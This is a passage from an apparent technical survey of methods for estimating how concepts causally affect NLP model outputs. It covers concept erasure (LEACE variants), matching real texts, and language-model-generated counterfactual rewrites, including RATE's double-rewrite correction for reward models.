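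He and colleagues developed TC-LEACE, a variant of LEACE that equalises means within each class of the task. It preserves any difference that arises because the concept and the task are correlated. In the four-point example, inputs with the same task label differ only in the concept coordinate, so TC-LEACE leaves the model's output unchanged and correctly gives the concept a score of zero.

He and colleagues designed the method for privacy and tested it on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, a treatment for it. A collapsed lung was visible in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The table uses the same ranking measure as their test on faces, so 0.5 is chance.

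| Detection on chest X-rays | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE removed much of the information a linear classifier needed for the diagnosis, yet tubes remained easy to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE hid the tubes about as well and removed much less of the diagnostic information. This suggests adjusting an erasure explainer for a confounder by erasing the concept separately within each of the confounder's values. That would require labels for every confounder and enough examples of each combination of concept and confounder values. Even in this dataset of 19,237 images, only about 100 of the images used to fit the eraser showed a tube without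 a collapsed lung.

Pont and Garth instead separate the unwanted concept from the task before erasing it. In their experiments, this raised accuracy for the worst-performing group by 21.89 points on average, with similar leakage of the concept. The method is less useful for explanation because the separation also changes the activations, so the change in the output combines the effects of the separation and the erasure.

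### A score of zero does not show that a concept is unused

The errors described so far mostly exaggerate a concept's effect, but erasure can also miss an effect entirely. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for texts without the concept, and +1 or −1 with equal probability for texts with it. Both groups have a mean of 0, so LEACE changes nothing, and every text gets an erasure score of 0. But if the next layer computes the coordinate's absolute value, the output is 1 with the concept and 0 without it, so the concept's effect is 1.

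Erasing the concept again at the next layer would catch this example, because the absolute values have different means. But each further edit also risks removing correlated information. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Earlier attempts used kernel methods, which make particular kinds of nonlinear patterns linear, but an eraser fitted with one kernel did not work well against classifiers that used other kernels.

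He and colleagues also tested a method that, like Oracle LEACE, uses each input's label to make the edit. In the two-coordinate example, the method leaves no noise in the score. On the X-rays, however, the edit made tubes easier for small neural networks to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. The detection measure was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than for the unedited vectors.

These tests train a new classifier on the edited vectors, so they show that information about the concept remains, not that the explained model uses it. That model is fixed and may have no layer that can extract the information. The same caution applies to Ravfogel and colleagues' result on log-linear guardedness, in which a second classifier recovered an erased concept from the outputs of the first. But if the explained model's later layers can extract more than a linear classifier can, a zero score is not evidence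 that the model does not use the concept.

### Vectors the model never produces

Erasure may also produce a vector that no real text would. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for women and 1 for men, with equal numbers of each, and LEACE sets it to 0.5 for everyone. One model accepts applicants if the coordinate is above 0.4, and another if it is above 0.6. Both models accept every man and reject every woman, so changing an applicant's gender always changes the decision. After erasure, the first model accepts everyone, which changes only the women's decisions, while the second rejects everyone, which changes only the men's. The erasure score therefore depends on how a model responds to 0.5, a value that no real applicant has.

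Because almost any edit disturbs a network, Elazar and colleagues compared erasing a concept with removing the same number of random directions. If random removal does as much damage, losing the concept cannot explain the damage. Belrose and colleagues used a similar control when they repeated the experiment on BERT. Erasing part of speech did the most damage at layer 11, but linear classifiers predict it best from earlier layers. This supports Elazar and colleagues' view that how well a concept can be predicted from a layer is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it there.

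The control matches the number of directions removed but not the information they contain. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so 18 random directions contain on average about 2% of the variance. The directions that covary with part of speech may contain far more, along with information about other properties of a word. Removing random directions may also leave the vectors closer to those the model normally produces. A stricter control would remove directions with as much variance as the concept's, or erase another concept that is equally correlated with the task.

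### Moving a vector to a target value

Some edits replace a concept's value instead of removing it. Gaintseva and colleagues derived one such edit, LEACE-Switch, from LEACE for concepts with two values. LEACE makes the covariance between the activations and the concept zero, whereas LEACE-Switch reverses its sign with the smallest possible change to the activations. To do this, LEACE-Switch subtracts exactly twice what LEACE subtracts.

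A simpler edit changes a concept from *c* to *c′* by adding the mean for *c′* minus the mean for *c* to every vector, so it also works for concepts with several values. The table shows each edit applied to the two-coordinate example, with *e*₁ as the protected label for SPLINCE.

| Edit | Vector after the edit | Output *x*₁ before minus after |
|---|---|---|
| True counterfactual | (*x*₁ − 2*z*, *x*₂) | 2*z* |
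| LEACE | (*x*₂/2, *x*₂) | *z* + *e*₁/2 − *e*₂/2 |
| Oracle LEACE | (*x*₁ − *z*, *x*₂) | *z* |
| SPLINCE | (*x*₂, *x*₂) | *z* − *e*₂ |
| LEACE-Switch | (*x*₂ − *x*₁, *x*₂) | 2*z* + *e*₁ − *e*₂ |
| Difference in means | (*x*₁ − 2*z*, *x*₂) | 2*z* |

LEACE-Switch gives the right average here only because the two values are equally common, and it doubles the noise along with the signal. In general, if a share *p* of inputs have the concept, it moves those inputs by 2(1 − *p*) times the difference between the means and the other inputs by 2*p* times that difference. For a symptom that 10% of patients have, these factors are 1.8 and 0.2, so the edit overshoots for patients who have the symptom and falls far short for those who don't.

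Gaintseva and colleagues point out that LEACE-Switch assumes every example either has the concept or belongs to its opposite, and that it always swaps both groups. Their more general method, MidSteer, drops these requirements and can turn one concept into another without also doing the reverse. They report that it changes concepts more reliably and with fewer side effects than ordinary steering (adding a concept vector to the activations) in language and image models. Those experiments test how well one can control a model's output, but not whether the change in output equals a concept's causal effect.

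Singh and colleagues proposed a related approach, Representation Surgery, in 2024. As Gaintseva and colleagues describe it, the edit gives one group of vectors the mean of another and can also match their covariances, assuming both groups are normally distributed. Matching covariances can make the edited vectors more like real ones from the target group. For the coordinate that is 0 without the concept and ±1 with it, this would remove the concept by shrinking the spread to zero, but it could not add the concept, because multiplying 0 by any number gives 0.

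Unlike erasure, these edits have a target, but they do not correct for confounding. In the four-point example, adding the difference in means changes the output by 1.2, twice the LEACE score, although the concept has no effect. In the CV model, the same kind of edit raises both women's scores by 7 points, because it moves everyone by the same amount. The woman who would have gained 13 points has a bachelor's degree, but as a man she would have had a master's. The edit instead raises her education from level 1 to 1.4, a level that no applicant has.

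## Matching: using similar real examples as counterfactuals

The edits in the previous section can give the explained model a vector that no text would produce, such as one with an education level of 1.4. Matching avoids this by running the unedited model on two real texts, the original and a similar one that has the target value of the concept. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on models such as GPT-4o, whose activations outsiders cannot access.

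### From two texts to an effect

To estimate the effect of changing concept *C* from *c* to *c′* for a text *x*, an analyst does the following:

1. Collect a pool of texts in which the concept has the value *c′*.
2. Rank them by similarity to *x* and keep the *k* most similar, *m*₁ to *m*ₖ.
3. Run the model on *x* and on each match, subtract, and average the differences.

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[f(m_i) - f(x)\big]$$

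The result depends heavily on what counts as similar. CEBaB's lobster review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", has four stars, or five with a friendly waiter. Suppose the explained model gives the same ratings, so the effect of better service is +1. The table lists three possible matches, all with good service. The first is from Gat and colleagues, while the other two reviews and all the ratings are invented.

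| Possible match | Other aspects that agree | Model's rating | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service" | Food, ambiance, noise | 5 | +1 |
| "Friendly waiter and lovely decor" | Ambiance, noise | 4 | 0 |
| "Friendly waiter, but terrible lobster and shabby decor" | Noise | 2 | −2 |

The first review is a good match even though it is about pizza. Like the original, it describes good food and a pleasant setting and doesn't mention noise. The third shares the words "lobster", "decor" and "waiter" with the original but is a bad match. It makes better service appear to lower the rating by two stars, when the food and decor actually lower it.

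### When the difference equals the effect

Let *x′* be the true counterfactual. The difference for a single match then has two parts:

$$f(m) - f(x) = \big[f(x') - f(x)\big] + \big[f(m) - f(x')\big]$$

The first bracket is the individual effect and the second is the matching error. An estimate of the average effect only needs the errors to cancel out over many texts, but an estimate of the effect for one text needs the error for that text to be small.

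The errors cancel out only if matched texts agree on every confounder. Under Pearl's back-door criterion, the matching variables must block every path between the concept and the output that starts with an arrow into the concept, and the concept must not influence any of them. In CEBaB's causal graph, the circumstances of the meal influence all four aspects, so an analyst estimating the effect of service should match on food, ambiance and noise, but not on the readers' star rating, because service influences it.

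The second condition, overlap, is that every combination of confounder values occurs with both values of the concept, so that comparable texts exist. If every restaurant with bad food also had bad service, matching could not estimate the effect of good service when the food is bad.

Gat and colleagues proved that explainers based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful on average. However, their definition of an approximate counterfactual requires the error to average zero. The theorem therefore applies only to matching methods whose matches meet this definition, and it does not show that matches chosen by any particular distance do.

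Researchers who study people rather than models face a similar problem when the confounders are in a text. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) reviews their methods, including matching. In *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019) asked how much of a text one has to keep to adjust for confounding. One of their examples is whether including a theorem helps a paper get accepted. The paper's subject, which the abstract reveals, is a confounder because more technical subjects call for theorems and may have different acceptance rates.

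"Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference" proves that if adjusting for a paper's whole text is enough, then so is adjusting for a summary that preserves either the propensity score (the probability that the paper has a theorem, given its text) or both expected outcomes, with a theorem and without. The summary can omit information that helps predict only the theorem or only the outcome.

This result applies to average effects, which Veitch and colleagues estimated with predictive models instead of nearest neighbours. Individual effects are harder to estimate. If a match differs in a detail that affects the model's output, it gives the wrong effect for that text, even if the detail is unrelated to the concept and so is not a confounder.

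Other researchers have developed text matching for causal questions. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues used text embeddings to study the effects of peer-review policies, and in 2025, Jiang and colleagues proposed a matching method called MTCR.

### Choosing a distance

**Propensity scores.** Gat and colleagues tested a version of matching that uses a classifier to estimate the probability that a text has the target value, then matches texts with similar probabilities. In the theorem example, the abstract may not reveal whether the paper has a theorem, but a restaurant review usually reveals whether the service was good. A good classifier would give the lobster review a probability of good service near 0 and every text in the pool a probability near 1. The closest match would then be the text whose service is hardest to classify, whatever it says about the food. This probably explains why the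 method did no better than random matching on CEBaB.

A score computed only from the confounders would avoid this problem, but it would still work better for estimating average effects than individual ones. In LIBERTy's CV data, applicants whose race, age and gender codes have the same sum have the same chance of each degree, but one may be older than another and therefore have more work experience.

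**Predicted concept values.** Approx, a simple baseline introduced by Abraham and colleagues, uses a classifier to predict every concept in each text. It then picks a random text that is predicted to have the target value and to match the original on all other concepts. In the lobster example, only the pizza review qualifies. Abraham and colleagues say Approx does not control for confounders, but Gat and colleagues say it controls for the other three aspects. The second description is more accurate if the predictions are right.

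Toker and colleagues proposed a less strict version, ConVecs. It joins each text's predicted probabilities for all concepts into one vector, then ranks candidates by the cosine similarity between their vectors and that of the text being matched. If the classifiers are certain and correct, this similarity is the share of concepts on which the two texts agree. The three candidates in the table would score 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25.

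ConVecs can therefore rank imperfect matches, but it treats all mismatches alike. A mismatch on noise counts as much as one on food, although food changes BERT's rating more than twice as much as noise does. When predictions are confident, ConVecs also places a bachelor's degree as far from a master's as from a doctorate.

**General sentence embeddings.** ST Match and PT Match represent each text as a vector, called an embedding, and again compare vectors by cosine. ST Match uses a Sentence Transformer, a model trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. PT Match averages the activations of a pretrained DeBERTa. Neither method requires labels for the other concepts, but their vectors also reflect topic and wording, so the review with the terrible lobster might rank above the one about pizza.

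**Embeddings trained on the task.** FT Match takes its embeddings from a DeBERTa model that Toker and colleagues fine-tuned to predict the dataset's label, such as an applicant's quality. This training should make the embeddings emphasise what matters for the task, which Toker and colleagues suggest is why FT Match did best on LIBERTy.

It can also hide a concept's effect. If the embedding contained only the label, the best match would be a text with the same label as the original. For the lobster review, that is the four-star review in the table, which gives an estimated effect of zero. A model that predicted the labels well would then appear to ignore every concept. On CEBaB, matching with an encoder fine-tuned on star ratings was worse than random matching at finding the direction of effects, as we would expect if this were happening.

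The risk depends on the causal graph. In LIBERTy's disease data, the disease causes the symptoms, so the label is a confounder and matched texts should share it. In the other two datasets, the concepts influence the label. FT Match did well on those too, so its vectors probably retain much more than the label.

Veitch and colleagues' theorem suggests that the pair of outputs expected under the two values of the concept is a safer target. For the lobster review, these outputs are four stars with bad service and five with good service, so its match should be a five-star review with good service.

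### An embedding trained to find counterfactuals

Gat and colleagues trained an embedding specifically for matching. They used four sets of texts for each training text and concept change. The table shows these sets for the lobster review and a change to good service.

| Set | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | ChatGPT changes only the service | The same review with a friendly waiter |
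| Matches | Real reviews with the same food, ambiance and noise values | The review of the pizza restaurant |
| Misspecified counterfactuals | ChatGPT changes a different aspect | The same review without the decor, and the waiter still rude |
| Misspecified matches | Real reviews that differ in at least one of the other aspects | A review of a loud restaurant with bland food |

The embedding should place the first set closest to the original, followed by the others in order. The third set is included because its texts are misleading, with almost the same words as the original but the wrong aspect changed.

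Training uses a contrastive loss, which is low when a text is closer to a preferred set *X*₊ than to another set *X*₋:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, X_+, X_-) = -\log \frac{\sum_{x_+} e^{s(x,x_+)/\tau}}{\sum_{x_+} e^{s(x,x_+)/\tau} + \sum_{x_-} e^{s(x,x_-)/\tau}}$$

Here *s* is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, and τ, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose each set contains one text. If the preferred text has a similarity of 0.8 and the other 0.6, the loss is log(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.13. If the similarities are swapped, it is log(1 + e²) ≈ 2.13, so training strongly discourages the wrong order. The full loss has one such term for each of the six pairs of the four sets, and together these terms favour the intended ranking.

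Gat and colleagues trained classifiers to predict each aspect and used them to sort the real reviews into matches and misspecified matches. They also used the classifiers to help filter out ChatGPT's counterfactuals in which another aspect had changed. They then fine-tuned a Sentence Transformer for each concept. After training, matching doesn't need ChatGPT. Training also doesn't use the explained model, so the same embedding can be used to explain many models.

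Tests by Gat and colleagues give little evidence that all this training data is necessary. With a pool of real reviews, the full method had an average L2 error of 0.65, compared with 0.66 for a version trained without any of ChatGPT's texts. No variant exceeded 0.67. The paper calls these differences insignificant.

The variants differed more when the experimenters added misspecified counterfactuals to the pool. The full method's error was 0.70, compared with 0.83 for a version trained without such texts. But an ordinary archive is unlikely to contain near-copies of the text under study.

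Adding the true, human-written counterfactuals to the pool reduced the full method's error much more, from 0.65 to 0.13. The embedding can evidently find a very good match when one exists. On real reviews, the contents of the pool limited the method's accuracy far more than the details of the loss did.

### Averaging several matches

Averaging over several matches cancels some of their errors. If the errors are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, averaging over *k* matches divides the error variance by *k*.

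Even without these assumptions, the triangle inequality guarantees that the L2 error of an averaged estimate is never larger than the average L2 error of the individual estimates. Under random matching, every match has the same expected error, so averaging cannot increase the expected L2 error. Gat and colleagues found that averaging improved every method they tested, including random matching, so this improvement alone does not show that a method finds good matches.

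When candidates are ranked by similarity, each additional match is less similar than the last, so averaging over more of them can make the estimate worse. In the lobster example, the best match gives +1, the best two average +0.5, and all three average −0.33. With Gat and colleagues' embedding, the L2 error in explaining DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) fell until *k* was about 20, then rose, and at about 100 it matched the error from a single match. These figures cover only concept changes with more than 250 candidates, so the best *k* may be lower for smaller pools. Gat and colleagues used 10 matches in their main comparison, and Toker and colleagues used 3.

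### Thin pools, wrong labels and differences in style

A pool can run out of good matches quickly. CEBaB's four aspects can each be positive, negative or unmentioned, which makes 81 combinations. Gat and colleagues' pool had about 730 reviews, an average of nine per combination, but they are unevenly spread. Across all of CEBaB's texts, including the edited ones, annotators agreed that the food was good in 5,726 but that the noise level was good in only 1,365.

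The problem is worse in LIBERTy. Its interviews with nurses have seven concepts besides the label, which can combine in 3,456 ways, but the benchmark provides 500 texts for building an explainer. Toker and colleagues therefore let Approx accept one mismatch when no exact match exists.

Some combinations of concept values are rare because of the causal structure. In the SCM, years of experience depend on age, so on average fewer than three of every 500 nurses are aged 24 to 32 and have at least 20 years of experience. An analyst who asks how a long career would affect the prediction for a young nurse will therefore rarely find a suitable text. A method that ranks texts by cosine similarity will still return the nearest one, however poor the match, so the analyst should check how similar it is.

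Errors in predicted concepts also produce bad matches. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time on each of the three aspects that should agree, and its errors are independent. Each pair of texts has six such labels, so about 47% of pairs would have at least one wrong label (1 − 0.9⁶). If the errors depend on the concept under study, for instance because the classifier rates food lower when the waiter is rude, they can bias even the estimated average effect.

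A match can agree with the original on every concept and still differ in length, syntax or tone. If these features are independent of the concept being studied, they do not bias the average effect, but they can distort individual comparisons. For example, if the model has learned that long reviews tend to be negative, it will give a short match for a long review a higher rating for a reason unrelated to service. Such differences may not cancel out when the pool of possible matches is small. This is one reason Gat and colleagues trained their embedding on rewritten texts, which keep most of the original's style.

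Each true counterfactual in LIBERTy keeps the original text's persona (invented background facts about the author) and the template for its structure. The CV data have 990 personas and 1,235 templates, or over 1.2 million combinations, so a pool of 500 texts will almost never contain one with the same pair. Matching can therefore give accurate effects for individual CVs only if the model being explained responds little to differences in persona and template.

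### Matching on mediators

Matching on more variables is not always better. In another example from Veitch and colleagues, some Reddit users label themselves as male or female, and the question is how the label affects a post's popularity. Gender may also influence a post's topic and tone, so comparing posts with similar text gives the direct effect of the label. The same formula gives the average effect of including a theorem for papers that have one. Which effect it measures depends on whether the text contains confounders or mediators.

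In the CV example, the two women have the same race and age codes and score 50 and 60. If the analyst matches each woman with a man who has the same degree as her, the men score 53 and 63. Both estimates are then 3, which is the direct effect, but the total effects are 13 and 3.

Suppose the analyst matches only on race and age, and lets education vary. Ignoring rounding and assuming the noise averages zero, the matching men have an average education of 1.6 and an average score of 59. The estimates are +9 for the first woman and −1 for the second. Averaged over all women with these codes, the method gives 7, the correct average total effect. But its estimate for the second woman has the wrong sign, because it compares her with men whose education is typical, while hers is unusually high for a woman with her codes.

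To recover individual total effects, the analyst would need to match each woman with a man who has the same noise terms, but real data doesn't include those terms.

This is a problem for the matching methods in LIBERTy, where the reference effects are total effects. Approx and ConVecs match on all the other concepts, including mediators. Methods that match on text embeddings are likely to match roughly on mediators too, because the mediators appear in the text.

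An analyst who knows the causal graph can leave the mediators out of the distance. To estimate the effect of gender in the nurse data, they would match on age, race and years of experience, but not on licence, department or seniority. The matches will then vary more, so the individual estimates will be noisier.

### Speed

Gat and colleagues report that matching is up to 1,000 times faster than generating counterfactuals. The table shows their timings, in seconds, for one match or one generated text per query.

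| Method | One query | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with the causal embedding | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Approx | 0.86 | 1.95 |
| Generation with a fine-tuned T5 | 0.84 | 84 |
| Generation with ChatGPT | 2.45–2.52 | 245–252 |

Matching's largest speed advantage, about 930 times, is over ChatGPT on 100 queries. For a single query, matching is about 30 times faster than T5 and 80 times faster than ChatGPT. The generation times for 100 queries are 100 times those for one, which suggests that they are for requests sent one after another, while matching processed the texts in parallel. Sending requests to ChatGPT in parallel would narrow the gap.

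The timings also exclude the time spent labelling the pool and training the embedding, so the advantage is greatest when an analyst has many texts to explain. Using 100 matches took no longer than using one, and increasing the pool from 250 texts to 1,000 made no measurable difference to the time. The analyst can store the explained model's outputs for the whole pool and reuse them for every query, whereas each generated text requires a new run of the model.

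## Counterfactual texts written by a language model

Matching fails when the pool contains no similar text with the target value of the concept. Counterfactual generation avoids this by having a language model edit the original text. The edited text can keep the author's background, wording and length, which matched texts rarely share, but errors in the edit make the estimate less accurate.

### From a causal graph to a prompt

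Gat and colleagues take the instructions for the edit from the causal graph. To estimate the effect of changing a concept from *c* to *c′* in a text *x*, an analyst does the following:

1. List the confounders, and instruct the rewriting model to hold them fixed.
2. For the direct effect, add the mediators to that list. For the total effect, leave them off, and preferably mention in the prompt that the change could affect them.
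3. Leave off colliders, which are variables that the concept and something else both influence, such as a review's star rating.
4. Have the rewriting model produce the new text, *x̃*.
5. Run the explained model on both texts and calculate *f*(*x̃*) − *f*(*x*).

The analyst can also generate several rewrites and average the results, as with matches.

Gat and colleagues produced rewrites of CEBaB reviews in three ways. They gave ChatGPT an instruction alone, gave it an instruction with three human-edited examples, and trained a smaller model, T5, on pairs of original and human-edited reviews. The prompts used only 12 human edits in total, three for each aspect, while training T5 required a whole dataset.

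Editing handles confounders better than matching because it keeps everything the rewriting model doesn't change, including confounders that the analyst forgot or has no labels for. However, an analyst may not be allowed to send private texts, such as job applications or medical messages, to another company's server.

### Two rewrites of a message about a cough

Gat and colleagues illustrate the choice between direct and total effects with a patient's message to an online doctor. The patient describes a severe cough, a sore throat and a changed sense of taste, and a classifier estimates which diseases are likely. In their causal graph, one disease causes coughing and loss of taste, and another causes a sore throat. A severe cough can also cause a sore throat. So when the cough is the concept under study, loss of taste is a confounder and the sore throat is a mediator.

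They had GPT-4 make the cough weaker under two different prompts. Both held the loss of taste fixed.

| Instruction about the throat | Cough in the rewrite | Throat in the rewrite | Effect estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the sore throat fixed | Mild and intermittent | Sore, and swallowing is a bit painful, as before | Direct |
| A cough could affect the sore throat | Mild and occasional | Slightly sore, with little pain on swallowing | Total |

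Suppose the classifier's probability for the second disease starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.20 for a severe cough, and by 0.40 for a sore throat or 0.20 for a slightly sore one. The original message gets 0.70. The first rewrite gets 0.50, so the direct effect of weakening the cough is −0.20. The second rewrite gets 0.30, so the total effect is −0.40.

GPT-4 wrote another version under the second prompt, in which the throat stayed almost as sore "despite the mildness of the cough". Gat and colleagues describe this as ignoring a possible consequence. But the message doesn't show whether the coughing or the second disease caused the sore throat. If the second disease did, this version could be the right counterfactual for this patient.

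They suggest generating several rewrites, and perhaps weighting them by how likely a sore throat is given the new level of coughing. This would be an improvement, but the weights would be slightly wrong for someone who already has a sore throat. Suppose the second disease gives 20% of patients a sore throat, a severe cough independently causes one in half of the patients who have it, and a mild cough never does. Then 20% of patients with a mild cough have a sore throat. Among patients with a severe cough, 60% have one, and a third of these would have it even with a mild cough. So for a patient with both symptoms, a third of the rewrites should keep the sore throat, but the suggested weights would keep it in only a fifth. If the other rewrites remove it completely, the correct average effect is −0.47, while the suggested weights give −0.52.

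### The order-faithfulness theorem

The theorem by Gat and colleagues that came up under matching has two halves. The first is that approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful, on average, for every data-generating process. They call *x̃* an approximate counterfactual if

$$f(\tilde{x}) = f(x') + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] = 0$$

where *x′* is the true counterfactual. The explainer takes each text in a dataset with both values of the concept, subtracts one output from the other, and averages the differences. Because the errors average zero, the expected result is the CaCE. An explainer whose expected score for every concept change equals the true average effect must also rank those changes correctly in expectation.

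The second half concerns explainers that use only recorded data: texts, the model's outputs on them, and each text's value for the concept under study. Any such explainer can rank two effects in the wrong order, given a small change to the data-generating process and a suitable model.

The proof adds a hidden confounder. Suppose a certificate raises an applicant's score by 3 points and volunteering raises it by 1. Suppose also that some employers pay for the certificate, and that all their employees have it and nobody else does. A second model is the same except that it also subtracts 4 points for the certificate and adds 4 for working for one of these employers. Every real applicant has both or neither, so the two models give the same recorded scores, and the explainer returns the same ranking for both. But in the second model, giving someone the certificate without changing their employer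 changes their score by 3 − 4 = −1, which is less than the effect of volunteering. The ranking therefore can't be correct for both models.

In general, let *d* be the amount by which the effect of changing *C*₁ from *c*₁ to *c*₁′ exceeds another effect. Let the hidden variable *C*₀ equal 1 exactly when *C*₁ has the value *c*₁′ in the recorded data. The new model is

$$f'(x) = f(x) - 2d\,\mathbb{1}[C_1 = c_1'] + 2d\,\mathbb{1}[C_0 = 1]$$

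where 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The two added terms cancel in recorded data. An intervention on *C*₁ leaves *C*₀ alone, so it lowers the first effect by 2*d* and reverses the order. The formula printed in the paper attaches both terms to the starting value *c*₁, which would raise the effect by 2*d* instead. This looks like a slip in the sign, and using the target value repairs the proof.

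### Whether rewrites and matches meet the premise

The first half of the theorem follows almost immediately from its premise that the errors average zero. The comparison between the halves is also uneven, because the explainer in the first half receives texts that are right on average, while the one in the second half can't run the model on any new text. The model in the proof takes the hidden variable as a direct input, which Gat and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A real model's output could depend on an applicant's employer only if the text contained some trace of it.

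Gat and colleagues count matches as approximate counterfactuals, but matching with a fixed embedding also fits their definition of an explainer that uses only recorded data, because it selects existing texts and subtracts the model's outputs on them. The two halves of the theorem can't both apply to matching in every case, so the matches must fail the theorem's premise for approximate counterfactuals under some data-generating processes. This happens in the certificate example, where everyone in the pool who has the certificate also has a sponsoring employer, so matching gives an effect of +3 when the true effect is −1.

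Generation can avoid this failure because it runs the model on a text that is not in the data. A rewrite that adds the certificate and leaves the employer unchanged gives the correct estimate of −1. However, a rewriting model that associates the certificate with certain employers might add one of those employers too, and then the estimate is +3 again.

No fixed prompt can meet the premise for every data-generating process either. Two worlds can produce the same texts even if gender influences education in one and a hidden cause influences both in the other. The true counterfactuals differ between these worlds, but a rewriting model given the same text and instructions will produce the same rewrites. The analyst therefore has to supply the causal graph, and if it is wrong, the theorem offers no guarantee.

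Ranking effects correctly requires weaker conditions than the theorem assumes. Suppose the first of two concept changes has the larger true effect, and let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be the explainer's average errors for the two changes. The explainer reverses their order only if *b*₂ − *b*₁ exceeds the true difference between the effects. An error that is the same for every change therefore doesn't alter the signed order, but it can alter a ranking by absolute size, such as LIBERTy's ranking for whole populations. For example, if the true effects are +1 and −2, an error of +2 gives estimates of +3 and 0, which reverses their ranking by absolute size. The theorem concerns only averages, so it doesn't guarantee a correct ranking for any individual text.

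### How rewrites go wrong

A rewriting model often changes more than it was told to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, even when told to change only one attribute. GPT-4 made smaller changes of this kind in the cough example, such as replacing "another strange thing" with "what's more peculiar". These edits don't affect the estimate if the explained model ignores style. But if the CV model gave 2 points for polished prose, rewriting a woman's rough statement as a man's and polishing it in the process would raise the score by 5 points, although the direct effect of gender is 3.

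Rewrites can also change too little. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, a reviewer calls a film the worst and writes that he kindly gave it "a 2 instead of a 1". GPT-4o's positive version calls it the best film but keeps the rating of 2. Few real reviewers would write such a self-contradictory text, so the explained model's output on it may be a poor guide to how the model responds to sentiment.

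Leaving out the consequences of changing a concept matters most when estimating total effects. A model asked to rewrite a woman's CV statement as a man's has no basis for changing her degree, because the link between gender and education exists only in LIBERTy's invented equations. Its rewrite would give the direct effect of 3 points, but the total effect for the woman with the bachelor's degree is 13. Adding the equation to the prompt would not fully solve this, because her statement contains her degree but not her noise term. If her race and age codes add up to 3, a bachelor's degree means that her noise term is between −0.7 and 0.3, but she would have a master's as a man only if it is at least −0.1. In CEBaB, where generation did well, human editors also changed one aspect at a time. LIBERTy's counterfactuals include the consequences of each change, and generation did worse than matching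 there.

The rewriting model may instead add consequences based on its own assumptions about the world. Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 edit tweets so that they seemed to come from people of different ages, genders and jobs. A tweet about feminism by a teenage girl began "OMG, like, I totally need feminism". When GPT-4 changed the writer's job to farmer, the tweet began with "Gosh" and set the incident it described in the fields. The model being explained is then responding to a stereotype of farmers, and it may respond quite differently to what farmers write. Averaging over more rewrites would not help, because it reduces random error but does not remove assumptions that the rewrites share.

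### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues developed the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE) to correct for side edits. They used it to study reward models, which score a language model's responses and help to train it. They aimed to estimate the direct effect of an attribute such as length or sentiment, meaning how much it affects the score when everything else in the response stays the same.

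RATE rewrites the text to the opposite value of the attribute, rewrites that version back to the original value, and compares the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original. If GPT-4o corrects typos every time, both rewrites are free of them, so typos don't contribute to the measured difference.

The proof of this idea requires two assumptions. One is that the side edits do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The other is that the score is a sum, *g*(*w*, *z*) + *h*(*ξ*), where *w* is the attribute, *z* is everything that rewriting never changes, and *ξ* is everything it might change by accident. For a text without the attribute, the two estimates are

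$$\text{single rewrite: } g(1,z) - g(0,z) + h(\xi_1) - h(\xi)$$

$$\text{double rewrite: } g(1,z) - g(0,z) + h(\xi_1) - h(\xi_2)$$

where *ξ*₁ and *ξ*₂ come from the first and second rewrite. These have the same distribution, so the last two terms of the double rewrite cancel on average. In the single rewrite they do not, because *ξ* comes from the original author.

To test this, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute with a known effect. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make almost no difference to a reward model. They then added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. The table shows the scores for two of these reviews and what each method would estimate from them as the effect of starting with a vowel.

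| Review | Original | Rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from single rewrite | Effect from double rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, typos in 30% of words | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

In the second review, GPT-4o replaced "My girlfriend" with "An ex-girlfriend" to get a vowel, then produced "My ex-girlfriend" when rewriting the text back. The change from "girlfriend" to "ex-girlfriend" is a side edit, but it appears in both rewrites, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

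Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate and the plain difference in average scores both became more negative as the experimenters added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. The single-rewrite estimate fails here because the typos are all in one group. Correcting typos raises the score whether the rewrite adds or removes the attribute, so the effect looks too small for texts that have the attribute and too large for texts that don't. If both groups had contained equally many typos, single rewrites could still have given the right average, because these errors cancel when they are equally large and the groups are the same size.

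A second test measured the effect of length on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, using 9,374 film reviews. Reber and colleagues made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. As this correlation increased, the plain difference in averages changed greatly. The estimate from single rewrites stayed close to zero, the expected effect, but became slightly more negative, while RATE's estimate did not change. Side edits therefore mattered much less here than in the test with typos.

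On several leading reward models, the plain difference gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. One of these models, from the company NCSOFT, was designed to reduce another model's preference for long responses. By RATE's estimates, the earlier model's preference was weaker than it first appeared, so the improvement was smaller too. The method is also affordable, as rewriting 25,000 reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60.

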